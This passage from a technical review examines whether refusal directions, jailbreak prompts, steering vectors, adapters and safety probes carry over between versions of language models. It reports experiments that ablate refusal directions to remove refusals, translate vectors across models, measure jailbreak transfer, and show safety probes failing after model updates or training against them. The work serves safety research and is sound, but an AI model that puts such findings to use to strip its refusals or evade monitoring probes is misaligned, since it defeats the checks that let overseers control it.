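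Separate pretraining runs therefore seem to produce refusal mechanisms that function similarly but use different coordinates. Chang and colleagues don't claim the rotated direction is the same as the model's own, though. In three models, rotated directions with a cosine of only about 0.5 to the closest candidate direction removed refusals about as well as the model's own direction. In three others, directions with a cosine above 0.9 had a relative rise of only 0.59 to 0.79. The rotation also relied heavily on the chat template's tokens, which are the same in every prompt.

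If the mechanisms are so similar, the runs must differ in how particular prompts affect them. Chang and colleagues tested this by changing one number per prompt, the activation's component along the model's own refusal direction at one late layer. They set it as far above or below that model's average as it was in a model from another run, measured in standard deviations. They then calculated how much closer the edited model's weaknesses came to the other model's:

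closure = (r after edit − r before edit) / (r within one run − r before edit)

For example, if the correlation rose from 0.82 to 0.90 and the correlation within one run was 0.984, the closure would be 0.08 / 0.164, or about 0.49. The measured closure averaged 0.492 over 12 pairs. Assigning the other model's values to the wrong prompts made the two models less alike. Making the same edit two layers earlier and at a different token position had almost no effect on average.

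About half of the difference between two runs' weaknesses therefore depends on how strongly each prompt activates the refusal direction at that layer. This is the clearest evidence that transfer of a direction and transfer of a prompt attack are separate questions. The evidence comes from one data recipe and models with 1 billion parameters. The other half of the difference is unexplained.

### New safety data on the same base model

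In the main experiment, the two models from each pretraining run were post-trained on the same examples in a different order. A developer who releases a new version would usually change the examples too. Chang and colleagues tested one such change by replacing all the safety examples in SFT, about 13% of the total, with the same number from other public datasets.

They had predicted that two models from one run would still have a correlation above 0.811 after this change, but it was 0.558. The table gives the correlations for the main data recipe, with the two sources of adversarial prompts shown separately.

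| Models compared | All prompts | HarmBench templates | WildJailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same run, same safety data | 0.985 | 0.983 | 0.987 |
| Different runs, same safety data | 0.814 | 0.773 | 0.854 |
| Same run, different safety data | 0.558 | 0.821 | 0.390 |
| Different runs, different safety data | 0.470 | 0.684 | 0.339 |

Most of the drop occurred on WildJailbreak, a dataset with separate training and test prompts. The original safety data included many of its training prompts, but the replacement data did not. On the HarmBench templates, the correlation within a run fell much less, from 0.983 to 0.821, and stayed slightly above the 0.773 correlation between different runs with the same safety data. This suggests that changing the safety data mainly alters a model's response to the kinds of attack the data covers, though Chang and colleagues split the results by source only after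 seeing them.

The new safety data also made the models harder to break, lowering the average non-refusal rate from 49% to 25% as measured by WildGuard. Correlations don't capture this drop, so a known attack could keep its rank while succeeding half as often.

The pattern of weaknesses was still just enough to identify the pretraining run after the change. With the full set of prompts, Chang and colleagues matched all 12 models to the right run, though in one case by a margin of only 0.001 in correlation. With 50 prompts, they found the right run only 14% of the time.

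### Small differences late in pretraining

Two models can also share most of a pretraining run. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) continued training one partly trained OLMo 2 1B checkpoint in six branches. Each branch received a different kind of text for its last 500 million tokens, about 1% of what the checkpoint had already seen. All six then went through the same SFT and DPO.

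After SFT, the branches refused harmful requests at nearly the same rate. DPO, which rewarded helpfulness and did not target safety, then lowered that rate by different amounts. Averaged over three test sets, it fell by 32.2 percentage points in the branch that ended on ordinary web text and by 24.0 in the branch that ended on text about harmful scenarios and safety. Reinforcement learning on an arithmetic task produced a similar gap, with drops of 16.9 and 6.1 points.

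Most of the protection disappeared when Lu and colleagues put the safety text before a block of filtered web text instead of at the end. The protection also shrank when the final block of safety text made up less of pretraining, from 9.1 points at about 1% to roughly half a point at about 0.01%. The protected branch also refused more harmless requests, so it had kept a general tendency to refuse.

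These tests show that an update unrelated to safety can undo part of the effect of earlier safety training, and that testing before the update would not reveal how much. The next training stage could weaken a developer's fix for a known attack in the same way. The tests used plain harmful requests, so they don't show whether particular jailbreaks would carry over between branches.

### What to expect from each kind of next version

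If a developer adds an adapter or continues fine-tuning the old chat model, how well an old attack works probably depends most on the data used in the update. Chang and colleagues did not test either case. In the sequential fine-tuning experiments described earlier, training on ordinary tasks made Mistral easier to attack, while adding refusals to the training data made it much harder. An old attack could therefore work better or much worse on the new version.

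Repeating post-training from the same base model preserves nearly all of the old weaknesses if only the order of the examples changes. That is a rather artificial best case for the attacker. The safety-data experiment is more realistic, and its correlation of 0.558 suggests that an old attack's chance of working depends on whether the new data covers similar attacks.

After a new pretraining run, the old refusal direction should fail unless someone converts it to the new model's coordinates. Prompt attacks should transfer better. When the data recipe and post-training stay the same, most of the loss in transfer comes from the new run itself. A new generation of a commercial model would usually change the safety data too, so the correlation of 0.470 is the closest comparison. The new generation may also change the model's size and architecture, which Chang and colleagues kept the same in each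 comparison.

Some prompt attacks work across models from different developers. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026) cites earlier work in which prompts made for two small open models succeeded more than 85% of the time on GPT-3.5 and more than 45% of the time on GPT-4 and Claude 1. Those models are now several generations old. More recently, *JailBound* (2026) reported that prompts made on a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters had average success rates of 24% to 50% on seven smaller Llama and Qwen chat models. Success rates were lowest on systems from OpenAI and Anthropic.

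Chang and colleagues' exact figures may not hold for a deployed model. Their largest models have 1 billion parameters and lack the separate input or output filters that a commercial service may have. The prompts also came from existing test sets, and a prompt tuned against one checkpoint might depend more on that checkpoint's peculiarities and transfer less well.

The most important missing case is deliberate patching, where a developer collects successful attacks and trains the next version to refuse them. Chang and colleagues removed test prompts that also appeared in their post-training data, so their results don't cover models that had already seen the exact attack. Replacing the safety data changed the models' responses most on the family of attacks that the old data had covered, which suggests that targeted training could have a strong effect. But the replacement did not target a known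 weakness, and it removed training examples of those attacks instead of adding them.

Tests on successive releases of a deployed model, or on a model before and after such a patch, would be more direct evidence. The search for sources did not cover either, so such tests may well exist. A useful test would train a model against half of the attacks known to work on it, then try both halves on the patched version and again after the next routine update. Results on the half left out of training would show whether the patch generalises to other attacks, and results after the update would show whether it lasts.

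## Can a steering vector or adapter made for one version be reused on another?

A steering vector often keeps part of its effect when the model it was made for is trained further. If the new version was pretrained again, the vector must first be translated into the new model's coordinates. Adapters are harder to reuse because their effect depends on the layers around them. Only some of the evidence is about refusal. Researchers have tested translated refusal vectors and have run old harm probes on updated models. But the main studies that swap trained vectors within a model family are about mathematical reasoning, and the adapter studies are about ordinary tasks and image styles, so they apply to refusal only by analogy.

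### The condition for direct reuse

An old vector works unchanged on a new model only if the coordinates of the residual stream mean the same thing in both models. In the two-number example from earlier, the harmful average was (5, 5), the harmless average was (2, 1) and r was (3, 4). Suppose a second model does the same computation with every activation rotated by a quarter turn, so that (x, y) becomes (−y, x). Its harmful average is (−5, 5), its harmless average is (−1, 2) and its refusal vector is (−4, 3). The dot product of the old and new vectors is 3 × (−4) + 4 × 3 = 0, so they are perpendicular.

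Adding the old vector to the new harmless average gives (2, 6). The average's component along the new refusal direction, (−0.8, 0.6), is 2 both before and after, so the addition has no effect on refusal. Rotating the old vector first turns it into (−4, 3), and adding that moves the harmless average to (−5, 5), which is the harmful average.

The texts used to find the rotation don't have to involve refusal. If one neutral sentence has the activation (1, 0) in the old model and (0, 1) in the new one, and another has (0, 1) in the old model and (−1, 0) in the new one, those two pairs determine the quarter turn. Real models need many more texts, and the fit is only approximate. Researchers often use an affine map, h_new ≈ A·h_old + p, which can also stretch the space and shift it by an offset p. A steering vector is a difference between two activations, so the offset cancels and the vector can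 be converted by multiplying it by A.

Fine-tuning starts from existing weights and is unlikely to rotate them all, because a complete rotation would leave the model's output the same and so wouldn't reduce the training loss. A new pretraining run doesn't start from existing weights, which is why refusal directions from separate runs were almost perpendicular until Chang and colleagues rotated them.

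Shared coordinates are not enough, however. The new version's later layers must also still respond to the vector in the same way.

### Reasoning vectors within a model family

Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026), in *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, swapped trained vectors among the base, chat and mathematics variants of Qwen2.5, and between the base and chat versions of Llama 3.1 8B. They kept each model's weights fixed and used reinforcement learning on mathematics problems to train one vector per layer, added to the residual stream. They then added one model's vectors, unconverted, to another model of the same size and family, and averaged its scores on six mathematics tests. The table gives the normalised gain, which is the improvement from another model's vectors as a share of the improvement from the model's own. This measure is similar to the relative rise in the ablation tests between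 pretraining runs.

| Model receiving the vectors | Vectors from the base model | Vectors from the chat model | Vectors from the mathematics model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, base | own | 0.38 | 0.32 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, chat | 0.94 | own | 0.31 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, mathematics | 0.36 | 0.21 | own |
| Qwen2.5 7B, base | own | 0.36 | 0.74 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, chat | 0.55 | own | −0.34 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, mathematics | 0.32 | 0.05 | own |
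| Llama 3.1 8B, base | own | 0.28 | – |
| Llama 3.1 8B, chat | 0.74 | own | – |

Sinii and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning largely preserves the directions that improve mathematical performance. "Largely" seems too strong, since the average gain across the 14 transfers is about 0.37. But 13 of the 14 gains are positive, so the transferred vectors usually kept some of their effect.

Much of the apparent advantage of moving vectors from the base model to the chat model, rather than the reverse, comes from the normalisation. In Qwen2.5 1.5B, the base model's vectors added 9.8 points to the chat model's score, and the chat model's vectors added 8.5 points to the base model's. The normalised gains are 0.94 and 0.38 because the base model gains much more from its own vectors than the chat model does from its own. The −0.34 also reflects a small drop, from 35.8 to 34.8, in a chat model whose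 own vectors raised its score by only 3.1 points.

The prompt format had a larger effect. The 0.74 for Llama's chat model comes from a test in which both Llama models used the same template. When Sinii and colleagues gave the chat model a different template, it scored 11.8 without vectors, 11.7 with the base model's vectors and 26.1 with its own. The base model's vectors no longer helped, although neither model's weights had changed. A developer who changes the chat template in an update could therefore break a vector that would otherwise still work.

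Some of what transfers may also be as simple as a push toward certain opening words. In a separate experiment on the 7B mathematics model, a vector trained only at the last layer mostly made the model more likely to begin its answer with "To". Adding that word to the prompt recovered about three quarters of the vector's gain. The swapped vectors acted at every layer, so opening words can't explain all of their effect, but related models may respond to the same ones even where their deeper reasoning differs.

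The layer where a vector is added also matters. Vectors added in early layers changed later activations in directions almost perpendicular to the vectors trained at those later layers. If the next version has more layers, someone reusing a vector has to find the right layer for it again.

In *Reliable Control-Point Selection for Steering Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Zhuang, Yoo and colleagues (2026) extracted a vector for reflection, such as pausing to check a result, from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. They subtracted it to make the model reflect less, and used the same vector on two other 1.5B models.

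| Model | Accuracy without steering | Accuracy with the vector | Change in reflection keywords per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen (source) | 60.8% | 78.4% | 39.1 to 10.7 |
| Nemotron-Research-Reasoning | 66.2% | 81.6% | 76.9 to 39.8 |
| DeepScaleR-Preview | 72.6% | 81.2% | 35.1 to 14.5 |

Zhuang and colleagues attribute the transfer to the models' shared architecture and similar training data. But the models are more closely related than that, because Nemotron and DeepScaleR both started from the source model's weights and were trained further with reinforcement learning. The result is therefore forward transfer to later checkpoints.

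The accuracy gains may partly come from shorter answers. The models had to finish within 4,096 tokens, and when Zhuang and colleagues allowed only 1,024, the source model's accuracy without steering fell from 60.8% to 18.2%. A vector that cuts out repeated checking lets more answers finish in time. The vector still had a similar effect on all three models, but a refusal vector wouldn't benefit from helping answers finish in time. Zhuang and colleagues also didn't compare the borrowed vector with vectors extracted from the two later models, so their results don't show what share of the possible effect transferred.

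### A behaviour that fine-tuning added

A vector can also fail in a model whose activation coordinates have not changed. *Steering Awareness* (Fonseca Rivera and Africa, 2025) trained LoRA adapters that let chat models report whether someone had added a vector to their activations and which concept it represented. Gemma 2 9B never reported an added vector before training, but afterwards it detected 90.8% of those representing concepts it had not seen in training.

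They then traced the effect of adding vectors at layer 28 of Gemma. By layer 41, the resulting changes had gradually turned towards a shared direction. An affine map predicted the change at layer 41 from the original vector. When they inserted this predicted change directly at layer 41, the model's probability of reporting an addition was 0.503. The probability was 0.502 when they added the vector at layer 28, and 0.309 for random noise of the same size.

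Fonseca Rivera and Africa also fitted a map with the adapter switched off. It predicted the original model's activations nearly as well, with a cosine similarity of 0.79 on new concepts, compared with 0.83 with the adapter on. But the change it predicted did not trigger a report in the fine-tuned model. They conclude that fine-tuning redirected an existing process towards a new output. They give no detection rate for this test, so the size of the failure is hard to judge.

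The original Gemma had no reporting behaviour to transfer, so this is a hard case for reusing an old vector on a newer model. A refusal vector from an old chat model is more likely to transfer, because refusal usually exists in both versions. The experiment is more relevant to refusals that an update adds, such as a new category of forbidden request or a second refusal mechanism. An old vector may be unrelated to those, even if the two models' activations are otherwise very similar.

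### Translating a vector into another model

Bello, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, propose that models with the same tokeniser and similar training data use a common set of features. If so, an affine map should convert one model's activations into another's. They tested this on Gemma 2 2B and 9B, whose residual streams have 2,304 and 3,584 dimensions. They ran both models on the same text (ten million tokens for the base models) and fitted the map to minimise the distance between the converted and actual activations.

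For refusal, Bello and colleagues extracted a difference-in-means vector from one model using 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts, translated it, and used it to push the other model away from refusing. GPT-4.1 rated whether the answers were harmful. They report that the translated vector had the same effect as the target model's own vector, whether it came from the smaller model or the larger one.

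This is direct evidence about refusal, but there isn't much of it. They averaged only 15 answers at each steering strength and reported the results only as curves. If 8 of 15 answers are harmful, the 95% interval for the true rate runs from about 30% to 75%, so the test could easily miss a large difference between the two vectors. Before fitting the map, they also chose layers where steering worked in both models, which requires knowing how the target model responds. Their formula also adds the offset p to the translated vector, although p should cancel. A large offset would push the activations in a direction unrelated to refusal.

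A broader test used multiple-choice questions about many other behaviours. For most of these behaviours, the translated vector changed the 9B model's preferences in a similar way to the model's own vector. However, Bello and colleagues note that another group working at the same time got mixed or negative results with affine maps.

Kim and Han (2026), in *Cross-Family Universality of Behavioral Axes via Anchor-Projected Representations*, translate between model families by way of 300 shared prompts, called anchors, taken from ordinary benchmarks. They record each model's activations on the anchors, subtract the average, and scale each one to length one. These activations form the rows of a matrix Â. For a refusal direction v, the product Âv is a list of 300 numbers, one for each anchor, that measure how closely v lines up with that anchor's activation. The lists are comparable even if the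 models have different numbers of dimensions. The researchers average the lists from several source models to get c, then rebuild a direction in the target model:

v' = Âᵀc

Here Â contains the target model's own anchor activations. The formula needs no harmful prompts from the target model.

A refusal direction rebuilt in Mistral 7B from Llama, Qwen, Phi and Gemma models changed how often Mistral refused. Raising the steering strength from −5 to +5 increased its refusal rate by 22 percentage points on prompts like those used for extraction, by 43 on JailbreakBench and by 46 on XSTest. A random direction had almost no effect. These figures compare steering away from refusal with steering towards it, so the change from the unsteered model is smaller.

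Gemma was an exception. Across ten behaviours, the lists from Llama, Qwen, Mistral and Phi had an average cosine similarity of 0.79 with each other but only 0.19 with Gemma's. A classifier trained on the other four families separated harmful from harmless requests in Gemma with an AUROC of 0.80, compared with 0.93 to 0.97 when one of those four was the target.

Kim and Han also chose the layer for each model, including the target, by how well its behavioural directions matched those of the other families. Choosing layers this way seems to require labelled examples from the target.

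The formula for v' can also distort the direction, even in the best possible case, where the source model is an exact rotation of the target. In that case v' = ÂᵀÂv, which stretches v along the axes where the anchors vary most. If that matrix multiplies the first coordinate by 4 and the second by 1, the direction (0.6, 0.8) becomes (2.4, 0.8), and the cosine between them is 0.82. By the earlier calculation, ablating the rebuilt direction would leave about 32% of the true one. Adding the rebuilt direction could still work well, and Kim and Han tested only addition. For ablation, the rotation that Chang and colleagues fitted between pretraining runs is stronger evidence that translation can work for refusal.

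### Adapters on an updated model

An adapter is harder to reuse than a steering vector because its output depends on the layer's input. A layer with a LoRA adapter computes (W + BA)x, where W is the original weight matrix, B and A are small trained matrices, and x is the layer's input. If an update changes W to W + D, the layer with the reused adapter computes (W + D + BA)x. The adapter still adds BAx, but x is different because the update also changed earlier layers.

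A two-layer model that takes a single number as input shows the effect. Suppose the layers multiply the input by 2 and then by 3, and an adapter raises the second multiplier to 4. For an input of 1, the adapter raises the output from 6 to 8. If an update changes the first multiplier to 3, the same adapter raises the output from 9 to 12, so it adds 3 instead of 2. If a new pretraining run produces a first multiplier of −2, the adapter lowers the output from −6 to −8 instead of raising it.

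*ReLoRA* (2026) describes an earlier method, PortLLM, that applies old LoRA weights to an updated model without retraining. This may not account for how the update and the adapter interact. *ReLoRA* instead readapts the old adapter, using its weights and the difference between the old and new base models. Retraining from scratch can also restore performance, but it becomes expensive for a developer with many adapters.

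*LoRA-X* (2025), a paper on image generation, restricts an adapter to directions that the base model's weights already use, so it can only strengthen or weaken existing features. A style adapter trained this way on one version of Stable Diffusion produced the same style in another version without further training, while an ordinary LoRA did not. An adapter that amplifies an existing refusal feature might similarly survive an update better than one that builds a new mechanism, but results on image styles are weak evidence for that.

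Sometimes the old adapter doesn't fit the new model at all. *Heirloom* (2026) considers personal adapters on phones, which store what a model has learned about one user after its release. In one upgrade, the new base model has fewer layers, three quarters of them use a different kind of attention, and its larger vocabulary numbers the tokens differently. The old adapter's matrices can't be attached to this model, so *Heirloom* proposes training a new adapter from the old personal model's behaviour. A developer could transfer refusals the same way, but the new adapter would probably also learn the old model's mistakes, as the distilled version of Mistral did in the sequential fine-tuning experiments.

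None of these adapter studies moves refusal training to a new version. However, *Steering Awareness* shows that an adapter made for another purpose can damage refusal. In Qwen2.5 32B, the adapter for detecting added vectors raised compliance with harmful requests from 1% to 23% without any steering, even though half of its training data was ordinary instructions. So even if an old adapter still works for its original purpose on a new version, its effect on refusal needs a separate test.

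### Safety probes and protective vectors

A safety probe computes a score from a model's activations and flags a request if the score passes a threshold. As in the earlier Tajik example, a fixed threshold can misclassify requests even when the scores perfectly separate harmful from harmless ones. An update that shifts every score equally may therefore cause the probe to flag harmless requests if scores rise, or miss harmful ones if they fall, without changing the AUROC.

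*Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) found that safety fine-tuning changes a probe's behaviour at a fixed threshold more than the same amount of general fine-tuning does. A safety update may therefore be more likely than a general one to disrupt the probe that monitors the model.

*Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) tested how well old probes worked after small updates that trained Qwen2.5 models to refuse. On the 3B model, ordinary probes lost roughly 8 to 10 percentage points of AUROC on XSTest. Storing the weights at lower precision, without new training, caused no comparable drop, and the paper reports that *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) found the same contrast. Probes that describe each activation by its similarity to anchor texts, much as Kim and Han do, lost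 less. On the 7B model, their average loss was between 0.1 and 1.2 points.

How well probes transfer from a base model to its chat version depends on the measure. Tsatsos found almost no change in AUROC when he moved probes from base models to chat models. But *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* cites a study in which probes from Qwen2.5 7B's base model became less accurate at most layers of its chat version. Both results can be true because accuracy, unlike AUROC, depends on the threshold. If the threshold explains the drop, resetting it may be enough, which takes less data than training a new probe.

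The same paper cites a study of compressed models in which a harm probe's AUROC did not reliably indicate whether the model still refused. A probe can therefore still have a high AUROC after an update that has weakened refusal.

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) tested an extreme case by training models against a harmfulness probe, which rewarded activations that the probe scored as harmless. Probes refitted during training turned by up to about 90 degrees. A fixed probe stopped working because the activations had shifted, but a newly fitted one could still detect harmfulness. Ordinary updates don't apply this pressure, so they should shift the activations less. The result suggests that refitting can make a monitor work again even after a very large change.

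An operator who reuses a protective vector, which is added to make a model refuse more, should set its strength again for the new version, using both harmful requests and harmless ones that sound alarming. Some refusal data supports direct reuse, since Du, Li and colleagues made Llama's chat model refuse 98% of harmless requests by adding a vector from another model trained on the same base. That shows the borrowed vector was strong enough, but an operator would want the model to refuse far fewer harmless requests. The right strength can also change between versions, because the refusal vector may grow or shrink during training and the new model may refuse more or less readily.

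Training penalties such as ProCon and RefusalGuard also depend on directions from a particular model. A developer can keep using those directions while fine-tuning that model, but after a new pretraining run the penalty would protect arbitrary directions rather than refusal. The developer would have to extract the refusal directions again or translate them to the new model.
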